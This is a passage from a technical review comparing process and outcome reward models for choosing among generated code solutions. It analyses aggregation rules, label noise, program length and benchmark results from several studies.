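The squared error on the finished program is then (1 − 0.475)² = 0.276. If the prefix label had been 0.475, the weight would have moved only to 0.495 and the error would have been 0.255. Raising the label reduces the error, so the correction goes up. In the real scorer, with billions of weights, a label rises if training on the higher value would improve the predictions for finished programs in general.

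Computing this effect exactly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large network. Zhang and colleagues approximate it by shifting the weights slightly in opposite directions and comparing the gradients of the prefix loss. They store a separate correction for every prefix because coding datasets are small, and a network that predicted the corrections would probably overfit. Training took 20,000 iterations on two A100 chips and updated only a small set of added weights.

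The corrected labels are hard to interpret. The scorer is prompted to judge whether the code is correct so far, but the Monte Carlo labels estimate whether the finished program will be correct, and the correction then moves those labels toward whatever best predicts whole-program results. That target is sensible for selection, but it brings the PRM closer to an ORM. A program with only one function has no unfinished prefix, so it supplies only a whole-program label in training, and FunPRM gives it one score, as an ORM would. Some solutions to hard LiveCodeBench problems had only one function. Removing either the function steps or the correction lowered FunPRM's score by less than one percentage point, or about one problem out of 131.

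### Combining the step scores

The rule for combining step scores can decide which program wins. Suppose a process reward model gives candidate X the step scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, and candidate Y the scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. X wins if the rule takes the mean, by 0.73 to 0.70, but Y wins if it takes the minimum, by 0.7 to 0.4.

| Rule | Score of a candidate | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
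| Minimum | Its lowest step score | 0.4 | 0.7 | Y |
| Product | All its step scores multiplied together | 0.324 | 0.343 | Y |
| Mean | The average of its step scores | 0.733 | 0.7 | X |
| Maximum | Its highest step score | 0.9 | 0.7 | X |
| Last | The score after its final step | 0.4 | 0.7 | Y |

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the chance that a step is correct, given that the steps before it are, then the product is the chance that the whole program is correct. The minimum is a simpler way to reflect that one bad step ruins a program. But if each score is the chance that a prefix will end well, the last score already accounts for the earlier steps, and multiplying the scores would count the same risk of failure several times. Under this second reading, candidate X looked promising for two steps and then went wrong. The mean and the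 maximum still give it credit for the start.

The product also favors short programs. Five lines that each score 0.9 give 0.59, while fifteen lines that each score 0.95 give only 0.46, even though every line of the longer program scores higher. The mean doesn't favor short programs, but it can barely change when a single line is badly wrong. In a program of twenty lines, lowering one score from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the mean by just 0.04.

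*SecCodePRM* (2026) describes a PRM for finding security flaws that combines step scores in a weighted average, with the riskiest steps counting most. This suits the task because one vulnerable line makes the whole program unsafe.

In practice, the rules can differ less than they seem to. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* finds that many existing PRMs often give their lowest score to the final step, which contains the answer. For those solutions, the minimum score is also the last score, so the PRM in effect works as an ORM.

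### The MiPS study

In 2024, Wang and colleagues published the most detailed study of these rules that includes code. Working with Google's PaLM 2 models, they introduced *model-induced process supervision* (MiPS), their name for training on soft Monte Carlo labels. The models are long out of date, but the results on noisy labels are still useful.

For the coding experiments, the smaller PaLM 2 model wrote 32 programs for each of 384 introductory MBPP problems. Each line was a step, and the same model completed every prefix 32 times. With seven lines per program, this comes to about 2.75 million completions. Wang and colleagues trained a PRM on the resulting labels and an ORM on pass-or-fail labels, and tested both on 500 other problems. They gave the ORM extra programs to make up for its smaller number of labels, and averaged the results over five training runs.

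The PRM beat the ORM by 0.92 percentage points on MBPP when its scores were combined by taking the maximum. Its leads in mathematics were 0.67 points on GSM8K and 4.16 on MATH. On 500 problems, a lead of 0.92 points is fewer than five problems, so the result is weak evidence that a PRM selects better programs than an ORM.

#### Why the maximum beat the minimum

The choice of rule for combining scores had a clearer effect. In every experiment, the minimum and the product did much worse than the maximum, and worse than the ORM. Lightman and colleagues, by contrast, had good results when they multiplied their scores.

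Wang and colleagues trace the difference to the labels. Human annotators mark a step as wrong when they see a mistake, so a low score is strong evidence against a solution. A low soft label may mean that the prefix contains a mistake, or that the prefix is fine but the model failed to finish it. Soft labels therefore tend to underestimate good prefixes, and a rule that uses the lowest score relies on the least reliable one. A high label is more reliable because most completions pass only when the hard part of the program is already right.

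Hard labels should have the opposite fault. A single lucky completion is enough to make a prefix count as correct, so these labels are too generous, and their high values are the less reliable ones. Wang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with three 7-billion-parameter models:

| Labels and rule | Llemma | MetaMath-Llemma | MetaMath-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, maximum | 54.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
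| Soft, minimum | 51.2% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Hard, maximum | 50.2% | 68.9% | 78.1% |
| Hard, minimum | 52.4% | 70.8% | 79.2% |

For all three models, the maximum did better with soft labels and the minimum did better with hard labels. Liu and colleagues combined hard labels with the minimum, which fits this pattern. Developers who change the label type should therefore retest the aggregation rule.

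When a program's score is the maximum of its line scores, it keeps a high score even after a later line ruins it. This weakness did less damage than one might expect because the PRM usually gave early lines lower scores than late ones, so the maximum tended to come from near the end of the program.

#### Why early scores hurt

Wang and colleagues also tried combining the scores of only the last few steps. Selection improved as they included a few more steps from the end, but in most experiments it got worse once they included the early ones. The next table shows the effect on MBPP when the scores are combined by adding their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which gives extra weight to scores close to 1. The PRM and the ORM were trained on programs generated by PaLM 2-S, the smaller PaLM 2 model.

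| Model that wrote the programs | No selector | ORM | PRM, all steps | PRM, last three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 41.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| PaLM 2-L | 42.4% | 56.6% | 55.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.2% | 67.6% | 67.6% | 68.2% |

With all its steps, the PRM was 2.6 points behind the ORM on programs from PaLM 2-S. Keeping only the last three steps put it 1.0 point ahead, so the choice of steps mattered more than the choice between a PRM and an ORM.

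Wang and colleagues' explanation is that it is hard to predict from a program's first lines whether it will be correct, so the labels on those lines are poor and the PRM learns little from them. Another reason, in code, is that candidates can share their first lines. All the candidates for the second-largest value begin with `def second_largest(xs):`. The label on that line depends on how hard the problem is and how good the completing model is, and it contains no information about which candidate is correct. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of any early line that many candidates share.

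#### When the last score is enough

If late scores are the most useful, the simplest rule is to use only the last one. The PRM then works as an ORM does, giving one score to the finished program. Wang and colleagues found that selecting by this score worked better than selecting with the ORM they had trained for that purpose, in some cases by a wide margin.

The ORM fitted its training labels well but generalised less well to new problems. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since the ORM had learned from additional programs. Wang and colleagues suggest that prefixes expose a model to more varied contexts, which keeps it from memorising surface features of finished solutions.

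A PRM can therefore beat an ORM even if scoring each step doesn't help it choose a program, because the gain may come entirely from training on prefixes. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to report the PRM's last score alone, alongside its combined score and the ORM's score. If the last score works as well as the combined score, a developer can train on step labels and then use the model as an ordinary ORM, without choosing an aggregation rule.

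## Direct comparisons on coding benchmarks

Few researchers have compared a PRM with an ORM on coding problems, partly because there are few PRMs for code to test, as Ahmadi and colleagues found. A fair comparison requires training both scorers. The MiPS study did this on MBPP, where the PRM led by 0.92 points. The widest comparison since then is the January 2026 evaluation of FunPRM.

### FunPRM's results

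Zhang and colleagues had each code model write eight programs per problem and let no selector run tests. They compared FunPRM, which scores a program function by function, with three other selectors:

- **Self-Certainty** has no trained scorer and picks the program that the code model wrote with the most confidence.
- **The ORM** started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as FunPRM and learned from finished programs for the same training problems.
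- **Skywork-PRM** is a public 7-billion-parameter PRM for mathematics and code that treats each line as a step.

The first test used 131 LiveCodeBench problems and o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, at its high-effort setting.

| Selector | Easy (31) | Medium (39) | Hard (61) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 89.7% | 57.4% | 77.1% |
| Self-Certainty | 100% | 86.5% | 59.8% | 77.3% |
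| Skywork-PRM | 100% | 87.2% | 59.8% | 78.1% |
| ORM | 100% | 89.7% | 62.3% | 79.4% |
| FunPRM | 100% | 92.3% | 63.9% | 80.9% |

FunPRM solved 106 problems and the ORM solved 104, a difference of one medium problem and one hard one. Skywork-PRM's scores by difficulty imply an overall score of 77.5%, not 78.1%, but either score is below the ORM's.

The second test used four weaker code models on 454 LiveCodeBench problems, which include the 131 above, and on 340 BigCodeBench problems.

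| Code model | Benchmark | None | Self-Certainty | ORM | Skywork-PRM | FunPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | LiveCodeBench | 33.1% | 29.1% | 35.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 28.2% | 28.4% | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | LiveCodeBench | 18.0% | 15.6% | 18.7% | 19.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LiveCodeBench | 16.9% | 16.1% | 18.0% | 18.7% | 19.6% |
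| Qwen3-Coder-30B | BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 47.1% | 46.8% | 45.9% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | BigCodeBench | 41.8% | 41.2% | 40.6% | 42.1% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | BigCodeBench | 40.9% | 37.9% | 40.6% | 40.7% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | BigCodeBench | 36.3% | 34.1% | 39.0% | 37.4% | 39.7% |

FunPRM came first in every row. It beat the ORM by 0.9 to 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench and by 0.7 to 4.2 points on BigCodeBench. Skywork-PRM, the line-level PRM, beat the ORM in five of the eight rows and lost in three. It also lost to the ORM with o4-mini. On BigCodeBench, both the ORM and Skywork-PRM sometimes did worse than no selection.

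One of FunPRM's larger leads, with DeepSeek-Coder on LiveCodeBench, should be treated with caution. The ORM scores 12.68% on medium problems and 1.91% on hard ones, exactly the same as with no selector. A selector that returns one program per problem should solve a whole number of problems, but 12.68% of the 141 medium problems is 17.9. The ORM may have given every candidate the same score, with ties counted as averages, or the figures may be a copying error. The medium and hard groups account for about five of the 12 problems by which FunPRM leads.

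### How much of the lead comes from step scores

With o4-mini, FunPRM leads by two problems, but a lead of fewer than six problems on a single set of answers cannot be statistically significant. On the larger sets, its leads range from two to 14 problems. A 14-problem lead on BigCodeBench would be significant if the two selectors disagreed on no more than about 50 of the 340 problems, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the selectors disagreed.

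FunPRM won all nine comparisons, but they aren't independent, so a sweep by chance is more likely than the 1 in 512 expected from nine coin tosses. The code models answered overlapping sets of problems, and all nine comparisons seem to rely on one trained copy of each scorer. If both scorers' results vary between random seeds as much as those of the ORM of Orlanski and colleagues, by 0.7 to 1.5 points, the gap between them would vary by about 1.0 to 2.1 points. FunPRM's average lead was 1.6 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.3 on BigCodeBench, so one lucky training run could account for much of that lead.

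The selectors may also have chosen from different sets of programs. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the other selectors used programs written with FunPRM's function prompt, or how often a random one of those programs is correct. If the others did not use them, and the prompt alone raised the success rate by a point, FunPRM would appear to select better than it does. Zhang and colleagues also omit the oracle ceiling, so readers can't calculate what share of the available gain each selector recovered.

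The prompt changes the code. Three computer science researchers compared FunPRM's programs with ordinary ones from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 100 problems where both were correct and 100 where both were wrong. They more often found FunPRM's correct programs easier to read and its wrong ones easier to reuse and fix. This is a good reason to use the prompt, but it is separate from better selection.

Even with identical programs, the ORM and FunPRM would differ in more than their use of steps, because the ORM is discriminative and FunPRM is generative. FunPRM also had more training examples, since each program supplies a label for every function, while the ORM used only finished programs.

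Zhang and colleagues removed FunPRM's two main ideas one at a time, again with o4-mini on the 131 problems:

| Scorer | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ORM with a numerical output | 79.4% | 104 |
| FunPRM without function steps | 80.1% | 105 |
| FunPRM without label correction | 80.2% | 105 |
| FunPRM | 80.9% | 106 |

The FunPRM paper describes its version without function steps as effectively a generative ORM. That version solves one more problem than the ordinary ORM and one fewer than FunPRM, so the fairest estimate of the gain from function-level scoring here is one problem in 131. Even that gain might come from differences in the sampled programs, because the version without function steps also lacked the function prompt.

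The earlier *DreamPRM-Code* reports the same scores as the FunPRM paper for the ORM, the full PRM and the PRM without label correction, at every level of difficulty, so the two papers should count as one result. It is unclear which setup produced the scores, because *DreamPRM-Code* describes a 3-billion-parameter scorer with a numerical output choosing among four programs, while the FunPRM paper describes a 7-billion-parameter generative scorer choosing among eight.

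Zhang and colleagues also applied FunPRM to HumanEval+ and MBPP+ without further training. It improved Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's results on both, which suggests that the scorer learned something general about Python code. However, they compared it only with using no selector, so an ORM might have transferred just as well.

### A later comparison on shared candidates

In November 2026, the same research group published a better-controlled comparison in *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues). They used the same 131 LiveCodeBench problems, gave every selector the same candidates, and reported the results of random and perfect selection. They did not include FunPRM, so Skywork-PRM is the only PRM in the comparison.

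JURIST is a 1.7-billion-parameter generative scorer that compares finished programs two at a time. Given the problem and both programs, it writes out its reasoning and picks the better one. After up to eight comparisons, the program with the most wins is selected. JURIST was trained by reinforcement learning, using unit tests to check whether it had picked a working program, without step labels.

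The table gives average scores over programs from four code models: o4-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B. The first two wrote four programs per problem, and the other two wrote eight.

| Selector | What it scores | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM | Each line | 7B | 51.2% |
| Random choice | Nothing | – | 53.0% |
| AceCodeRM | One finished program | 7B | 54.2% |
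| Skywork-Reward-V2 | One finished program | 8B | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek GRM | All the finished programs together | 16B | 55.6% |
| RM-R1 | Two finished programs | 7B | 56.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | One finished program | 1.7B | 56.9% |
| JURIST | Two finished programs | 1.7B | 58.0% |

The PRM, Skywork-PRM, scored lowest, below random choice. Nearly all of its shortfall came from programs written by DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, on which it scored 68.7%, compared with 76.0% for random choice and 87.0% for perfect choice. On the other three models' programs, it averaged 45.3%, the same as random choice.

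Skywork-PRM's DeepSeek result is too poor to be chance. All four programs passed on 83 of the 131 problems and all four failed on 17, so selection could only matter on the remaining 31. Choosing at random would return a working program on an average of 16 or 17 of those 31. Skywork-PRM chose a working program on 7, more than three standard deviations below that average, so something about the wrong programs must have raised their scores. JURIST chose a working program on 28. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model that Qin and colleagues also used to compare programs in pairs, did so on 30, but it cost $106 for the whole set, compared with $0.23 for JURIST.

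These figures are good evidence against using Skywork-PRM on contest problems, but much weaker evidence against step scores in general, because the selectors had different base models and training data. The results also depend on the benchmark. On the 148 hardest BigCodeBench tasks, Skywork-PRM scored 35.2% (52 tasks), compared with 33.8% (50) for DeepSeek GRM and 35.9% (53) for JURIST.

Together, the two papers show how much a selector's score depends on the candidates. With o4-mini on the same 131 problems, Skywork-PRM scored 78.1% in the FunPRM evaluation and 74.1% in the JURIST one. This gap of 4 percentage points is more than twice FunPRM's lead over its ORM.

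Reading two programs side by side and reasoning in writing seems to help more than scoring parts of one program. Before any training as a judge, the small model behind JURIST scored 79.9% on the DeepSeek programs, above random choice and 11 points above the PRM. But a proper test would require training a PRM on JURIST's data, which Qin and colleagues did not do.

### Step labels from mathematics only

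The ORMs and PRMs with the most similar training come from an older study of reward models for reinforcement learning. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained both types with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of chat, mathematics and code. The PRMs also learned from Monte Carlo labels on the intermediate steps in mathematics, but for code they learned only from whether the finished program was correct.

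In best-of-64 selection on MATH-500, a 500-problem mathematics test, the PRM beat the ORM at both sizes. On LiveCodeBench, for which the PRM had no step labels, it beat the ORM at 9 billion parameters but lost at 32 billion. On a set of graduate-level science questions, also without step labels, the PRM lost at the smaller size and won at the larger. Hou and colleagues show these results only as charts, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. They conclude that step labels help on the kind of task that has them but transfer poorly to others, and they recommend collecting such labels for every kind of task.

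One would expect reversals like these if the mathematical step labels had no consistent effect on code. Neither PRM was trained with step labels on code, and both kinds of scorer learned to rate a program as a whole. On code, the PRM was therefore in effect an ORM with extra training in mathematics. The experiment tests the effect of that extra training, but it can't show what step labels on code or step-by-step scoring of code would do.

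### Studies that compare PRMs with each other

Mathematical training did better when compared with another PRM. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues built two PRMs from the same 72-billion-parameter model, each with 400,000 training examples. One was trained on step labels for mathematics, and the other on solutions to programming problems whose steps a language model had labeled. The scores below are for choosing among samples from three code models.

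| Code model | Benchmark | None | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval+ | 81.1% | 81.5% | 86.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | MBPP+ | 72.2% | 73.7% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LiveCodeBench | 14.2% | 15.6% | 22.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | BigCodeBench | 49.0% | 50.7% | 54.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | HumanEval+ | 82.9% | 85.8% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
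| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | MBPP+ | 77.0% | 77.6% | 78.8% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | LiveCodeBench | 25.8% | 28.2% | 30.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | BigCodeBench | 57.5% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | HumanEval+ | 84.8% | 86.8% | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MBPP+ | 70.9% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | LiveCodeBench | 36.1% | 40.1% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | BigCodeBench | 54.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% | 53.1% |

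The mathematics PRM did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, the code PRM did better in two, and they tied in two. On average, the mathematics PRM gained 4.7 points over no selection and the code PRM gained 3.8. Both usually beat the vote, though neither helped QwQ-32B-Preview on BigCodeBench.

Chen and colleagues conclude that PRMs generalise well from mathematics to code, but poor code labels could also explain their result. For mathematics, they started from existing step labels, many of them human, and kept only steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. If the code labels were checked less, a PRM trained on better code labels might have outperformed the one trained on mathematics.

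A third possibility is that most of the ability came from the base model, which was trained on a great deal of code before either PRM's training began. Chen and colleagues had no ORM built from the same 72-billion-parameter model, so their results can't rule this out. The results show that a large PRM can be a useful selector for code, but not that it needs step labels to be one. The study also names pass@N as the upper bound but gives no value for it on code, so we don't know what share of the possible gain each PRM recovered.

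*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of building a PRM. The first, ThinkPRM, writes out a check of every step before it gives a verdict. It was trained on 1,000 such checks of mathematical solutions, containing about 8,000 step labels. The second, a discriminative PRM built from the same 14-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 712,000 labels.

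On 200 LiveCodeBench problems, with programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ThinkPRM beat the discriminative PRM by 4.5 points, or nine problems. The advantage was clearest with many candidates. Another discriminative PRM for mathematics, trained on many step labels, also performed poorly on these problems.

This result favors written reasoning over a direct score when the subject is unfamiliar. It provides little evidence about combining step scores, because neither scorer combined any. ThinkPRM writes its check, then judges whether the solution is correct, and its score comes from that judgment alone. The discriminative PRM uses only its last score. ThinkPRM also uses far more computation, since it can write thousands of words per program.

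Step labels improved ThinkPRM's training on mathematics. Khalifa and colleagues trained a second version on checks they had selected only for a correct final verdict, ignoring the verdicts on individual steps. That version was clearly worse at guiding a search on MATH-500, even with almost twice as many examples. Nobody has run the same test on code. Raising the number of training checks from 1,000 to 65,000 improved results on mathematics but lowered them on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that more mathematical training can hurt performance elsewhere.

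### The results together

Every code model in these studies is well behind the strongest models of December 2026. The most recent, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, is about a year old, and with it the choice of selector could affect the result on only 31 of 131 problems. With a stronger model, that number would be smaller, so leads of one or two points may not carry over to current models.

The table gives the first scorer's lead over the second in each comparison. A comparison is controlled if both scorers chose from the same programs, started from the same base model and trained on the same problems.

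| Study | Scorers compared | Problems | Lead in points | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiPS | PRM and ORM | 500 from MBPP | +0.9 | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | FunPRM and ORM, o4-mini | 131 from LiveCodeBench | +1.5 | Partly; programs may differ |
| Zhang and colleagues | FunPRM and ORM, four code models | 454 from LiveCodeBench | +0.9 to +2.7 | Partly; programs may differ |
| Zhang and colleagues | FunPRM and ORM, four code models | 340 from BigCodeBench | +0.7 to +4.2 | Partly; programs may differ |
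| Zhang and colleagues | FunPRM with and without function steps | 131 from LiveCodeBench | +0.8 | Partly; programs may differ |
| Zhang and colleagues | Skywork-PRM and ORM, five code models | LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench | −1.7 to +1.5 | No |
| Qin and colleagues | Skywork-PRM and three ORMs | 131 from LiveCodeBench | −5.7 to −3.0 | Same programs, different training |
| Hou and colleagues | PRM and ORM | LiveCodeBench | Ahead at 9B, behind at 32B | Yes, but no step labels on code |
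| Chen and colleagues | Mathematics PRM and code PRM | Four benchmarks | +0.9 on average | No ORM |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Generative PRM and discriminative PRM | 200 from LiveCodeBench | +4.5 | No ORM |

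## What decides whether step scores improve the ranking

On code, PRMs score a few points higher than ORMs in some setups and lower in others. Which does better may depend on the number of steps, the noise in the step labels, whether solutions recover from mistakes, the match with the training data, the difficulty of the problems and the available compute. Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from mathematics and exam questions, so it applies to code only where programs behave the same way.

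### Four scorers on the same base models

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest test, training discriminative and generative versions of both an ORM and a PRM from shared base models. They did not test program generation.

For mathematics, they used the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues. A solution counted as correct for the ORMs only if every step was correct. Both kinds of model therefore learned from the same human judgments, but only the PRMs' labels showed where the mistake was. When choosing among 16 solutions per problem on GSM8K and MATH, discriminative PRMs beat discriminative ORMs, and the smaller of the two discriminative ORMs did worse than majority voting. The generative scorers did better than the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM.

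The PRMs lost this advantage on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects. The generative ORM did best overall, with no marked weakness in any subject, and the generative PRM did worst. The discriminative ORM and PRM were about equal. The pattern held for solutions from five models and for three base models. The generative ORM also did best on graduate-level science questions from a separate benchmark. On medical and legal questions, both generative scorers beat the discriminative ones.

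The two experiments differed in several ways. For MMLU-Pro, a language model labeled the steps instead of humans, and the solutions included more long chains in which a mistake was later corrected. Lee and colleagues tested each of these factors further.

### The number of steps

A single wrong step score can cause a correct program to be rejected. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, independently of each other, and a program is rejected if any of its steps is. The probability of rejecting a correct program is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, if it is scored as five functions, and 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, if it is scored as 40 lines.

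Real PRMs can do worse. The next table shows the share of fully correct solutions that each PRM marked as containing a mistake. It uses results from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Alibaba's Qwen team.

| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Monte Carlo labels | 8.8% | 28.1% | 58.7% | 45.6% |
| Trained on a model's judgments | 1.0% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 4.6% |
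| Trained on human labels | 4.7% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17.1% | 37.8% | 68.1% | 58.1% |

Skywork-PRM, which did worse than random choice on one set of LiveCodeBench candidates, has the most false alarms on all four sets. The PRM trained on a model's judgments has the fewest, partly because it flags few mistakes, real or not. It located only 24.7% of the real mistakes on OlympiadBench.

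*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* gives the closest figures for code. Its PRM for bug-exposing tests had a precision of 80.8% and a recall of 78.6%, which imply that it misjudged more than a fifth of the good steps and more than a fifth of the bad ones. If errors were independent, a PRM with that error rate would reject about 70% of correct five-step solutions.

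#### False alarms on wrong programs

False alarms harm selection less than one might expect from these numbers, because they also remove wrong programs. Suppose three of eight candidates are correct, each wrong program has one faulty step, and the PRM rejects that step 60% of the time. The selector picks at random among the programs with no rejected step, or among all eight if none is left. It succeeds 63% of the time with five-step programs and 60% with 40-step programs, compared with 37.5% for random choice. If only one of the eight is correct, it succeeds 30% of the time with five-step programs and 26% with 40-step programs.

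Differences in length are a bigger problem. A wrong five-step program avoids rejection 37% of the time, and a correct 40-step program does so 45% of the time. A short program that skips difficult cases can therefore do nearly as well as a longer one that handles them.

The minimum, the product and any rule that stops at the first rejected step all have this problem. The last score ignores false alarms on earlier steps, and the maximum ignores low scores. The mean reduces the effect of false alarms and real bugs equally. On MMLU-Pro, Lee and colleagues found little difference between the minimum, mean, product and last score, with the minimum slightly ahead. The simple arithmetic therefore probably overstates the danger, because in practice errors are not independent and a low score doesn't always mean rejection.

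#### The theorems on length

Lee and colleagues also proved that a PRM's error grows with length under certain assumptions. They multiply the step scores together and measure the error in the logarithm of the product. The proof for the discriminative PRM makes three assumptions about the random part of each step's log-error:

- Its variance, averaged over the steps, is at least σ².
- Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance of closer ones is never below −ρ.
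- σ² is greater than 2kρ, so neighboring errors can't cancel out completely.

For a solution of T steps, it follows that

expected squared log-error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T.

For the generative PRM, sampling the written check adds variance τ² per step, so the bound becomes (σ² + τ² − 2kρ)T. For either ORM, the expected squared error is at most a constant that does not depend on T.

The ORM result follows almost directly from the assumption that the variance of an ORM's error stays below a fixed limit at any length. A network may well make larger errors on a 200-line program than on a ten-line one. The analysis also assumes that a correct result requires every step to be correct, which rules out recovery from an earlier mistake. It covers the product of the step scores, whereas the main experiments used the minimum.

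A scoring error shared by all candidates doesn't affect their ranking, however large it is, but independent noise makes ranking harder as programs get longer. Suppose a faulty line lowers a program's total log-score by 1 on average, and each line adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A correct program then outscores a faulty one of the same length 94% of the time with five lines and 71% of the time with 40. Averaging the log-scores instead of adding them doesn't change these percentages, because it divides the signal and the noise by the same number.

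#### Evidence on length

On MMLU-Pro, Lee and colleagues sorted solutions into eight groups by length, from one or two steps up to 14 or more. The PRMs became considerably worse than the ORMs at telling right from wrong solutions as length increased. They also compared each scorer's gain over majority voting in a subject with the average number of steps there:

| Scorer | Correlation between gain and length |
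|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | +0.316 |
| Discriminative PRM | −0.058 |
| Generative ORM | +0.399 |
| Generative PRM | −0.608 |

With 14 subjects, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so only the generative PRM's correlation is significant. The discriminative PRM's gain shows no clear relation to length.

No comparison on code varied the number of steps while keeping the programs and the source of labels the same. FunPRM, which scores a few functions per program, beat Skywork-PRM, which scores each line. This result fits the theory, but the two models also differed in their training data and prompts.

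### Noise in the step labels

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping some of the human step labels in the mathematics data and retraining the PRMs. The discriminative PRM got much worse at separating right from wrong solutions on GSM8K, while the generative PRM was affected less. Label noise may therefore explain why the discriminative PRM lost its lead outside mathematics, but not why the generative PRM came last.

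The generative PRM's weakness seems to come from the filter on its training examples. The filter kept a written check only if it matched the known labels on every step up to the first mistake, and checks of long solutions rarely did. On MMLU-Pro, this left 94,156 checks for the generative PRM, compared with 171,780 for the generative ORM, whose checks only had to match the final verdict.

As a result, the PRM learned from unusually short solutions. Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch in length between training and test solutions with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average number of steps by which lengths must shift for one distribution to match the other. The distance was 3.08 for the generative PRM and 0.53 for the generative ORM. The generative PRM also gained less over majority voting in subjects with a larger mismatch (correlation −0.625). Relabeling the steps with a stronger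 model and loosening the filter did not fix the problem. Developers who filter written checks of code this way should compare program lengths before and after filtering.

#### Better labels

The Qwen team found that filtering also changes which kind of Monte Carlo label works best. On the raw data, hard and soft labels gave similar results. After the team removed solutions on which the Monte Carlo labels and a model judge disagreed, hard labels were clearly better, both for best-of-8 and for finding mistakes. Requiring more than one successful completion for a hard label made both results worse.

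Repeated checking can also reduce noise in step labels. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a model check each mathematical solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The votes agreed with the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, versus 76% for a single check. A PRM trained on the voted labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, slightly higher than the 66.4 scored by a PRM whose labeling model had seen the reference answer. Seeing the answer led the labeling model to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in those that failed. A model that labels lines of code after seeing the test results may make the same mistake, although the study did not test this.

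#### PRMs that estimate their own reliability

Several PRMs from 2026 predict how far a step score can be trusted. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, introduced BetaPRM, which learns from the number of successful completions instead of treating their share as exact. For each step, it predicts a success probability μ and a concentration κ, which together define a bell-like curve over the possible probabilities. The standard deviation of that curve is

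√(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

BetaPRM ranks solutions by their mean μ, minus a penalty for the share of steps with a high standard deviation. With μ = 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.20 at a concentration of 4 and 0.05 at a concentration of 99. In best-of-16 on mathematical problems with images, BetaPRM beat standard PRMs by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the base model.

A PRM can also misjudge a prefix when the model that completed the prefixes for its training labels differs from the model that writes the candidates. If the first finishes a prefix correctly 75% of the time and the second only 25%, a PRM that accurately predicts the first model's success rate will score the prefix far too high for the second. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a group of reward models. The method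 gives more weight to the reward models that best fit held-out completion counts, then shifts some weight towards lower predictions. This improved both reward accuracy and the choice of solutions on problems with images.

For best-of-N on code, this mismatch should matter mainly for early step scores. A finished program passes or fails regardless of which model might have completed it, so using only the last score avoids the problem. These studies tested neither method on code.

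### Recovering from a mistake

PRMs usually learn from data that labels every step after the first mistake as wrong. This makes them likely to reject a solution that contains a mistake and later corrects it. Lee and colleagues found that PRMs did particularly badly on the ProcessBench solutions with at least one faulty step but a correct final answer, which make up 15.3% of the benchmark. Increasing the base model from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, perhaps because the larger PRMs had learned the rule about first mistakes more thoroughly.

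Lee and colleagues tested whether the ORMs scored solutions by the final answer alone by replacing the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' performance dropped sharply, and more for the larger models, so they were using the reasoning.

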